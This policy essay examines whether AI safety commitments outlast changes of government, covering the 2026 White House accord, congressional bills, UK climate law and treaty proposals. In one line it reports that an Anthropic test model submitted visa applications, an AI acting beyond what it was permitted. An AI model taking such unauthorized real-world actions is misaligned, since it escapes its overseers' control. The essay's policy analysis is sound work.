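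Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the accord's four "layers". Each company must monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It must also bring in an independent outside auditor and appoint a committee of independent directors to receive the findings. According to Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the text. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

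A group of officials called the Super Intelligence Force runs the policy under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The group warned companies against reporting incidents late but did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

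The latest White House position dates from 3 December. The six signatories agreed to form internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By the end of January they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to hold the first meeting of the board committee. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

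Five of the six companies had signed pledges with the Biden White House in 2023. The new pledges are stricter in one respect, because they require a permanent outside auditor and a board committee. But Trump's accord does not show that Biden's commitments lasted. It came 20 months after the reporting duty had ended, and the companies and officials who wrote it were responding to new events.

The accord may still affect partisan sorting. Now that a Republican president has signed on to outside audits, Republicans will find it harder to dismiss them as a Democratic idea. That advantage could disappear if Democrats treat the accord as a favor to the companies, which have good reason to prefer it to a law. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises corporate clients to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and state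 attorneys general. Companies that follow the advice may promise less, or promise more vaguely, because a broken promise can become evidence against them.

### Where the talks in Congress failed

Members of both parties in Congress agree on more than the lack of a law suggests. By September 2026 several bills had sponsors from each side:

- **Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal** proposed a program in the Energy Department to test advanced models, including for the risk that people lose control of them. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it".
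- **Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran** wanted to require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown.
- **Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan** wanted the largest developers to publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risks.

Hawley's argument is the most direct attempt to turn informal testing into a lasting commitment, because the next president could end the testing without telling anyone. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed leaders for a vote, but they did not get one. According to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, none of the eleven AI bills that House committees approved that summer had reached the floor by mid-September.

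Preemption was the main obstacle. The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that it also contained a voluntary federal testing program and a duty to disclose mass layoffs caused by AI. Many Republicans saw a single national rule as the reason to legislate at all, while many Democrats and safety groups thought a modest federal standard was not worth the suspension of state laws. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for advanced AI but thought the preemption clause made it harmful on balance.

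The sponsors and four more members from the two parties introduced the central part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Some Democrats still objected to its three-year preemption in September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), although House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries cited the bill as an example of his party's work.

The parties also disagreed about whether rules should bind companies. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that a moratorium would give China the lead. Tillis, who rejected Trump's talk of a hoax, still thought the industry should first decide what it needed, and Congress could then codify some of it. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted strong federal standards and independent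 testing.

In a letter to the Senate on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signers asked for mandatory standards set by government, compulsory independent audits and no federal override of stronger state laws, and described this as the minimum they would accept. The signatories included the progressive Demand Progress Action and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, so support for binding rules crossed ideological lines more easily outside Congress than among party leaders.

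The most promising Senate talks involved Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. They built on an AI accountability bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress. Cantwell did not take part. On 29 September, the day of the White House accord, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that Cruz was frustrated and said the committee could not act before the weeks between the election and the new Congress. The accord made legislation somewhat less urgent. The same day, Johnson promised "steady hands" on AI but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

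By 4 December members of Congress had put forward stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary can block a model that is unacceptably dangerous |
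| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (D) | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Lori Trahan (D) | Independent organizations | The government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. It would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of AI research, and it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. CAISI would have far more power than it had under Biden, even though Lutnick renamed it to free innovators from its standards. This is a small example of policy feedback, because the bill gives new duties to an existing office.

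Hashim and colleagues describe Schiff's licensing plan as, in effect, a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. If they are right, the administration's practice now differs from the text of the June order, which expressly avoids licensing.

The bills have become more ambitious, but Republican support has not grown. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, which no longer preempts stronger state laws, though Trahan says they are still talking. Maloy is therefore the only Republican behind any of the three proposals. The pattern suggests a possible compromise in which Republicans get a single national rule and Democrats get strong requirements, but nobody has yet managed to negotiate it.

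In November Democrats won both houses of Congress, and they take control in January 2027. They will control the committees and the schedule, but Trump can still veto bills. If all 56 Democratic senators support a bill, they need four Republicans to end debate, and 11 Republicans plus two-thirds of the House to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the threat of a veto favors light regulation aimed at the main concerns. Krehbiel's theory leads to the same forecast, because in it the president's position determines how far policy can move.

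Any law that passes would come from a divided government. If Ragusa's findings apply to AI, such a law would be somewhat less likely to be repealed than one passed by a single party, while Maltzman and Shipan's findings suggest that Congress would amend it sooner. Timing could be a greater danger, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in the middle of 2027, they would take effect around the end of 2028, a few weeks before the next president took office. Companies and officials would have had little time to build anything around the measures that was worth defending.

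### Nine cases compared

| Commitment | Legal form | Change of power | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company pledges, 2023 | Voluntary pledge | Biden to Trump, 2025 | Company practice, though the White House stopped asking |
| Reports on powerful models, 2023 | Executive order | Biden to Trump, 2025 | Nothing |
| Rules on agencies' use of AI, 2024 | Budget office memo | Biden to Trump, 2025 | Most of the text, without notice to individuals |
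| US testing institute, 2023 | Government office without a statute | Biden to Trump, 2025 | Voluntary testing, under a new name |
| UK testing institute, 2023 | Government office without a statute | Conservatives to Labour, 2024 | Its main work, renamed in 2025 |
| UK bill on powerful models, 2024 | Election promise | None since Labour made it | No bill by the end of 2025 |
| Canada's AI bill, 2022 | Bill that never passed | New Liberal prime minister, 2025 | Nothing |
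| Bletchley and Seoul agreements, 2023–24 | Declarations and pledges | Changes in Washington and London | Published company frameworks, but a weaker focus on safety at summits |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, 2025 | State statutes | None in either state | Both are still law, against federal opposition |

The table is weak evidence that testing institutes are durable and duties on companies are not. Two institutes survived a change of party, but if each had only an even chance of surviving, both would still have survived one time in four. The two decisions were also not independent. Lutnick renamed the American institute four months after Kyle renamed the British one, and ministers in London were watching Washington.

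The table also lacks the most useful comparison, which is whether a national statute on advanced AI would have outlasted a reporting duty in an executive order. Neither the United States nor Britain had such a statute when its government changed. South Korea did. Its legislature passed the AI Basic Act, which includes safety duties for models above a computing threshold, in December 2024 under a People Power Party government. The Democratic Party won the presidency in June 2025, and the act took effect the following January. But the Democratic Party already held a majority in the legislature that passed the act, so the new government was keeping a law its own side had supported. The Canadian bill and Labour's promise are evidence about how hard it is to pass such a law, not how hard it is to keep one.

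Trump has been in office for less than two years, while in Ragusa's data the risk of repeal rises for about ten years after a law passes. The technology also changed over those two years. Without Mythos and the incidents of the following summer, the administration might never have gone back to testing, and CAISI might by now have kept its staff but lost its purpose. We can't know what would have happened if the models had been less alarming.

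The presidency has not changed hands since Trump made his own commitments. The next change is due in January 2029, and a successor who disliked the September accord would not need to revoke it.

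## Building commitments to last: the UK Climate Change Act and proposals for AI

The AI accord of September 2026 will last only as long as presidents and companies want it to. By contrast, in 2008 British politicians passed the Climate Change Act, which was meant to bind governments of every party until 2050. It is the clearest test of a law designed to outlast the politicians who passed it, although it does not restrict a new technology. The costs of cutting emissions come early and the benefits come decades later, so each government has a reason to leave the work to the next.

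The *Climate Change Act 2008* has four main parts:

- **A legal target.** The energy secretary has a duty to cut Britain's greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The original target was at least 80% below the level of 1990.
- **Carbon budgets.** Each budget limits total emissions over five years, so one cold winter does not put the government in breach. Ministers must set it by 30 June of the 12th year before it begins, and both houses of Parliament must approve it.
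- **An independent committee.** The Climate Change Committee publishes advice on the level of each budget. Ministers who choose a different level must publish their reasons.
- **Reports to Parliament.** The committee reports on progress every year, and the government must respond.

In June 2026 the energy secretary, Ed Miliband (2026), proposed a seventh carbon budget of 535 million tonnes for the five years from 2038 to 2042. That is an average of 107 million tonnes a year, about 87% less than in 1990. Britain will hold at least two general elections before this budget begins.

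Ministers can change the percentage in the 2050 target without a new act, but only after significant developments in climate science or in international law or policy. A government that wants to change it for any other reason has to ask Parliament to amend or repeal the act. That has to be done publicly, but it takes only a simple majority. The act doesn't fine ministers who miss a carbon budget, but campaigners can go to court. In 2022 and 2024 they persuaded the High Court that the government's plans for meeting its budgets did not satisfy the act.

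### From 463 votes to 3 to a promise of repeal

Gordon Brown's Labour government introduced the bill, and David Cameron, the Conservative leader, had his own reason to support it: he was trying to change his party's image. He had gone to the Arctic and hugged a husky, a trip many people saw as an attempt to "detoxify" the Conservatives, according to Smith School's *Conservative's plan to scrap net zero target* (2025), from an Oxford University research center. The House of Commons passed the bill by 463 votes to 3 on 28 October 2008. By then, the target had risen from 60% to 80%, according to AEF's *Climate Bill to demand that international aviation emissions are ‘taken account of’* (2008), from a group that campaigns on aviation and the environment.

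These numbers make Conservative support look broader than it was. An earlier vote in June had gone 344 to 3, but the Labour MP Colin Challen (2008), in *Official Opposition And Climate Change Bill [lords]* complained that far fewer than a third of Conservative MPs had voted for the bill. Challen wanted to embarrass the Conservatives, and MPs often stay away when they know the result. Even so, a lopsided vote is little evidence of what absent members thought.

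The act then survived a coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats from 2010, Conservative governments from 2015 and Labour's return in 2024. In 2011 the Treasury resisted the fourth carbon budget, and the coalition agreed to it only with a promise of a review in 2014, which left the budget unchanged. In June 2019 Theresa May, a Conservative prime minister in her last weeks in office, used the act's procedure to raise the target for cutting emissions from 80% to 100%, or "net zero", which means that removals from the air must balance any remaining emissions. The Commons agreed without a recorded vote. When Boris Johnson's government set the sixth budget in 2021, a small committee of MPs handled it without a full Commons debate, according to *Analysis* by ECIU, a group that supports climate action.

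The policies for meeting the targets were less secure. In September 2023 Rishi Sunak delayed a ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035, while promising to keep the 2050 target. Ministers also left the Climate Change Committee without a permanent chair for about two years from mid-2023, under both Conservative and Labour governments.

Kemi Badenoch, who became Conservative leader in 2024, first abandoned the 2050 target and then, on 2 October 2025, promised to repeal the whole act. The Conservative Party's *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) argued that the law forced ministers to adopt policies that raised energy bills and drove industry out of Britain, and promised a new strategy that would put cheap energy first. Theresa May called the pledge a "catastrophic mistake" and said it "upends 17 years of consensus", according to Carbon Brief's *Badenoch backlash*.

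Votes on the seventh carbon budget confirmed the split. On 24 June 2026 the Commons approved it by 329 to 93. All 85 Conservatives who voted opposed it, as did all six voting MPs from Reform UK, the right-wing party led by Nigel Farage (TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026)). A day earlier the House of Lords had voted 61 to 60 for a motion that regretted the budget but did not block it. Lord Deben, a former chair of the climate committee, was the only Conservative peer to vote against the motion.

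On 27 November Badenoch went further and announced that all Conservative candidates at the next election, due by August 2029, must sign a "covenant" that includes repeal. She said she didn't want MPs complaining after a victory that they hadn't known the plan, according to *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign 'covenant' on leaving ECHR* (Self, 2026).

### What the act's design could not protect

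All four parts of the act are still law in December 2026, and the target is stricter than the original, though the parties no longer agree on the act. It counts as durable under the definition used here because its substance survived the changes of government in 2010 and 2024. But every government so far has included a party that had voted for it, and, as with South Korea's AI law, none has wanted to end it.

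Voters have also become less supportive. Fisher (2026), in *Net Zero by 2050 law loses majority support*, reports polling by Deltapoll, which has asked the same question since 2019. Approval of the net-zero law was 59% in 2023, 54% in 2024, 52% in 2025 and 46% in 2026, when disapproval was still only 19%. Sunak's retreat came between the first two of these polls, which fits the theory that politicians move first and voters follow. But the timing doesn't rule out other causes, such as energy bills, and the published totals aren't broken down by party support.

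The act's commitments also became harder to meet. In 2008 the target was 42 years away, and much of the early progress came from power stations, where most people did not notice the change. Later cuts affect people's homes and cars. Similarly, the 14-day limit on embryo research met little opposition until it began to restrict what people wanted to do.

Cameron's reason for backing the act did not last either, because a party that no longer needs to look modern gains little from a climate law. Ministers now appeal to energy prices. Opening the debate on the seventh budget, the climate minister Katie White spoke of heatwaves but also of two fossil fuel price shocks in barely five years (Westminster Brief (2026)). The Lords motion blamed the budget for raising energy prices. When a law's supporters defend it mainly by its effect on bills, opponents can attack it whenever bills rise.

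In *Designing policies that intentionally stick* (2014), the political scientists Andrew Jordan and Elah Matt used the European Union's climate policies to study whether governments can create policy feedback on purpose. Many of Pierson's examples were accidental. Congress, for instance, did not grant pensions to Civil War veterans in order to create a lobby. The British act helped create defenders, including wind developers with long contracts and a committee with a staff and a legal role. The main employers' organization, the Confederation of British Industry, criticized the Conservatives' pledge to repeal the act. These groups may make repeal harder, but they could not keep the party from promising it. The act gave households nothing as visible as a free visit to the doctor, so few voters would notice a personal loss if it were repealed.

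### Rules for a hostile government

The act assumes that ministers will carry out duties they dislike if the law makes neglecting them embarrassing enough. *AI policy must fail gracefully*, an essay on American policy in the magazine Asterisk, is more pessimistic. It argues that just as engineers design aircraft that can still land after an engine fails, AI laws should be designed to keep working when the executive branch does not want them to, because "one's allies will not be in power forever".

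Its main example is whistleblower protection. Suppose an engineer finds in pre-release tests that a model can help someone attack a power grid. Her managers ignore her warning and fire her when she tells the government. Most existing protections cover people who report violations of the law, and few laws apply to what she saw. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill, would protect her if she reasonably believed that the company was failing to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

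She would first complain to the Labor Department. If it gave no final decision within 180 days, she could take her case to a federal court. Hostile officials could delay her case for about six months by doing nothing, but they could not stop it that way. They could still issue a hurried decision against her before the deadline. Asterisk accepts this weakness but argues that officials would at least have to take a position on the record.

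The court route addresses the problem that undid the TikTok law, which only the attorney general could enforce. A dismissed engineer has a personal loss and a reason to sue. But the protection covers only the person who gives the warning, so a court could award her back pay while the company released the model anyway.

The Asterisk essay also proposes that Congress have its own technical advisers, as it did in the Office of Technology Assessment. Congress created the office in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995 without repealing the law that set it up, so an independent body can close even while its statute remains in force. The essay also proposes a federally funded network of experts, based at the Federal Trade Commission, to help state attorneys general judge AI products. It concedes that this would probably need a Democratic president and at least one Democratic chamber. A plan that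 only one party would pass seems unlikely to be safe from the other. The commission is also less independent since Donald Trump dismissed its Democratic members in March 2025.

Asterisk looks for ways around an unwilling government. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, looks for what such a government might still agree to do. Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, suggests working on three things at once:

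- Advocates can try to persuade politicians and the public that AI safety matters.
- They can propose measures that reduce AI risks and also serve a goal the government already has, such as testing models for national security, preparing for cyberattacks or using AI to develop vaccines. Whittlestone insists that the second benefit must be genuine and not a disguise.
- They can draft rules that have no chance today and keep them ready for an incident that changes politicians' minds.

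Events since Trump's return support much of this. Both testing institutes survived once ministers redefined them around security. The incidents of summer 2026 gave Congress the kind of opening Whittlestone had described, and bills were ready. But Mark Zuckerberg, rather than a safety advocate, drafted the September accord. A prepared draft helps only if the negotiators want it, and a crisis also gives companies a reason to write their own.

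### Treaties on the nuclear model

A domestic law cannot bind foreign developers, so many proposals for AI look to arms control. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some propose an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under a plan called "Chips for Peace", after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace", member countries would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely, and together keep key inputs such as chips from countries outside the group. In a third approach, adapted from nuclear deterrence, rival powers would hold back from a race to superintelligence because each could sabotage the other's data centers.

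Critics object that nuclear technology and AI are too different to compare usefully. Uranium is a physical material that inspectors can weigh and seal, whereas anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it. States built the first bombs, but private companies build the leading AI models. AI also has thousands of ordinary uses, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has persuaded governments that AI is a common danger.

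Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without being close. It can supply concepts, warn against plans that failed, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, and make ambitious ideas respectable enough to discuss. We learn something even from finding that a nuclear method would not work for AI. This is a fair defense of the research, though a weaker one of any particular treaty. Hatz notes that reasoning from history is difficult because there is only one nuclear age and nobody can rerun it. These problems also limit what the successes prove.

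Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, because few companies can make them and large training runs need many of them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building training limits into the chips, keeping a worldwide register of who owns them, and controlling their production and export. Together, these measures would give governments a "pause button" to stop training runs above an agreed size. However, some of the hardware does not exist yet, and the system would miss a dangerous model that had already leaked.

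Members of a treaty need a way to catch cheating. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international arrangements. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of another at short notice, and the accused country cannot refuse. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a secret weapons program with more than 50,000 workers. The program came to light only when scientists working in it defected in 1989 and 1992, which is a point in favor of protecting AI whistleblowers too.

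But inspections do not protect an agreement from domestic politics, as the Iran nuclear deal showed. Hatz identifies four areas of research: early control of a technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic regulation. None is mainly about whether a commitment survives a change of governing party, so the literature contains little on this question.

The history of American arms control suggests a conflict between what lasts at home and what other countries will accept. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required little of the United States and kept the support of both parties, while limits on America's own weapons became a partisan fight. An AI agreement that mainly kept chips from other countries would probably be easier to sustain in Washington, but it would resemble the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A treaty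 with China would have to restrict American companies, and it would face the kind of partisan fight in the Senate that New START did.

### How the design features have performed

Advocates usually recommend a statute over an executive order, and the quick end of Biden's reporting duty supports them. But the TikTok law and the technology office were both statutory, and that did not protect them. A law also needs someone outside the executive branch who can enforce it, as British campaigners did when they took ministers to court over their climate plans. A testing law could let state attorneys general enforce it.

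Independent bodies have lasted better than the duties they supervise. The climate committee still publishes its advice, Britain's embryo regulator is asking for new powers, and the two AI testing institutes, which put little burden on companies, survived a change of governing party. Unlike the institutes, the climate committee has a legal duty to report every year, and the government has a legal duty to respond. A similar rule for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American testing office, would cost little. Senators and reporters would notice if a required report failed to appear, whereas people outside government might not notice if voluntary testing stopped.

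State laws served as a backup when the federal government lost interest in AI safety, though Congress can still override them. Differing state rules also give companies a reason to lobby for a single weak federal law. State laws may last longer if several states adopt the same text, as New York largely did with California's, because companies then have less to gain from federal preemption.

The rules on AI have few organized defenders. The September accord could create some, because the companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Auditing firms would then have a business to protect, and they might prefer a legal requirement to a promise that clients can drop. But their fees would come from those clients, so they could defend audits that are easy to pass. Insurers may be better defenders, since they lose money when a model they have covered does harm.

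Agreements that parties support for different reasons have the most mixed record. Such support sustained the Non-Proliferation Treaty through every change of president and gave the climate act 463 votes. It proved more durable for the treaty because each new suspected weapons program reminded both parties why they wanted inspections, whereas Cameron backed the act to improve his party's image at the time. The shared interest in testing AI for cyberattack and biological weapons risks looks more like the interest in the treaty. Neither party is likely to stop worrying about foreign hackers, although one may decide that testing does not stop them.

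### The case against entrenchment

The features that protect a good rule from its opponents also protect a bad one. Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in 1789 that the earth belongs "to the living", and that every law should expire after 19 years, by which time about half of the adults alive when it passed would have died. On this view, politicians who design a policy to survive the next election take a choice away from voters who disagree with them.

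Most American legal scholars think Congress may not entrench an ordinary law by, say, requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal it. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule challenged that view in 2002, partly because legislatures already limit their successors in other ways, such as by running up debts. The proposals for AI do not go as far as the arrangement Posner and Vermeule defended, because a future majority could repeal the law in the same way as any other.

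The British act is a good answer to Jefferson's worry. The Conservatives could still promise to repeal it, and voters know from that promise exactly what they would get. The act only made it hard to drop the target quietly, which arguably gives voters more control. But even if a law can be repealed, contracts, agencies and lawsuits can make change slow and expensive, and a government elected to end the policy could reasonably complain about that.

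Leaving a technology alone can also bind future voters. Parliament can repeal a law in a few weeks, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have copied it. This is a strong argument for entrenching rules against irreversible harm, such as requirements to test whether models can help with biological weapons. It does not justify entrenching rules on chatbot advertising or hiring software, where a later government could fix rules that proved too strict or too weak.

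A more practical objection is that AI changes quickly. Section 230 outlasted most politicians' support for it, and a rule on AI could go out of date much faster. Suppose a law covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. After three years, a developer could match a model trained at the threshold with about 4 × 10^24 operations, and the law would not apply. As chips got cheaper, more and more harmless models would also exceed the threshold.

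A sunset clause would force Congress to review the law, but it would also require supporters to find the votes to keep it, rather than opponents to find the votes to repeal it. If 45 senators support a permanent testing law, they can block its repeal, but they cannot on their own renew one that is about to expire. If a permanent law had a 2% risk of repeal each year, it would have a 74% chance of lasting 15 years. A law that expired every five years would need a 90% chance of renewal each time to do as well. With an 80% chance each time, it would get through three renewals only about half the time.

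Expiry dates also have the same weakness as the yearly funding bans on embryo research, which Congress tends to renew without reading. A short extension keeps the old text in force and postpones the argument. Sunset clauses are therefore best for untested rules that their own supporters doubt. They are worst for rules against rare disasters, because a few years without one will make the rule look unnecessary just as it comes up for renewal.

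Scheduled reviews can do the same without the risk that the law suddenly lapses. Under the climate act, Parliament votes on a new carbon budget every five years, and if it rejected one, the 2050 target and the earlier budgets would still stand. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a similar process for computing thresholds, in which an expert panel would meet regularly and lower the threshold whenever a model reached a known level of ability with less computing than before. The European Union's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its threshold without a new law.

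But officials with the power to adjust a threshold could loosen it until it covers nothing. The Climate Change Act guards against this by letting ministers change the target only for specified reasons and after taking independent advice, and by making them explain any departure from that advice. An American law could write the duty to test into the statute and let an agency set the threshold under the same conditions. Courts could then overturn a change if the agency ignored the advice without giving a reason.

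Regular votes also give opponents repeated chances to fight. The sixth carbon budget passed through a committee almost unnoticed, while the seventh split the Commons along party lines. Supporters of a rule may prefer quiet approval, but that is more open to the charge that voters never had a say. A 12-year horizon would be far too long for AI. A review every two years would fall once in each Congress, giving every new majority a routine chance to change the threshold before deciding whether to attack the law itself.
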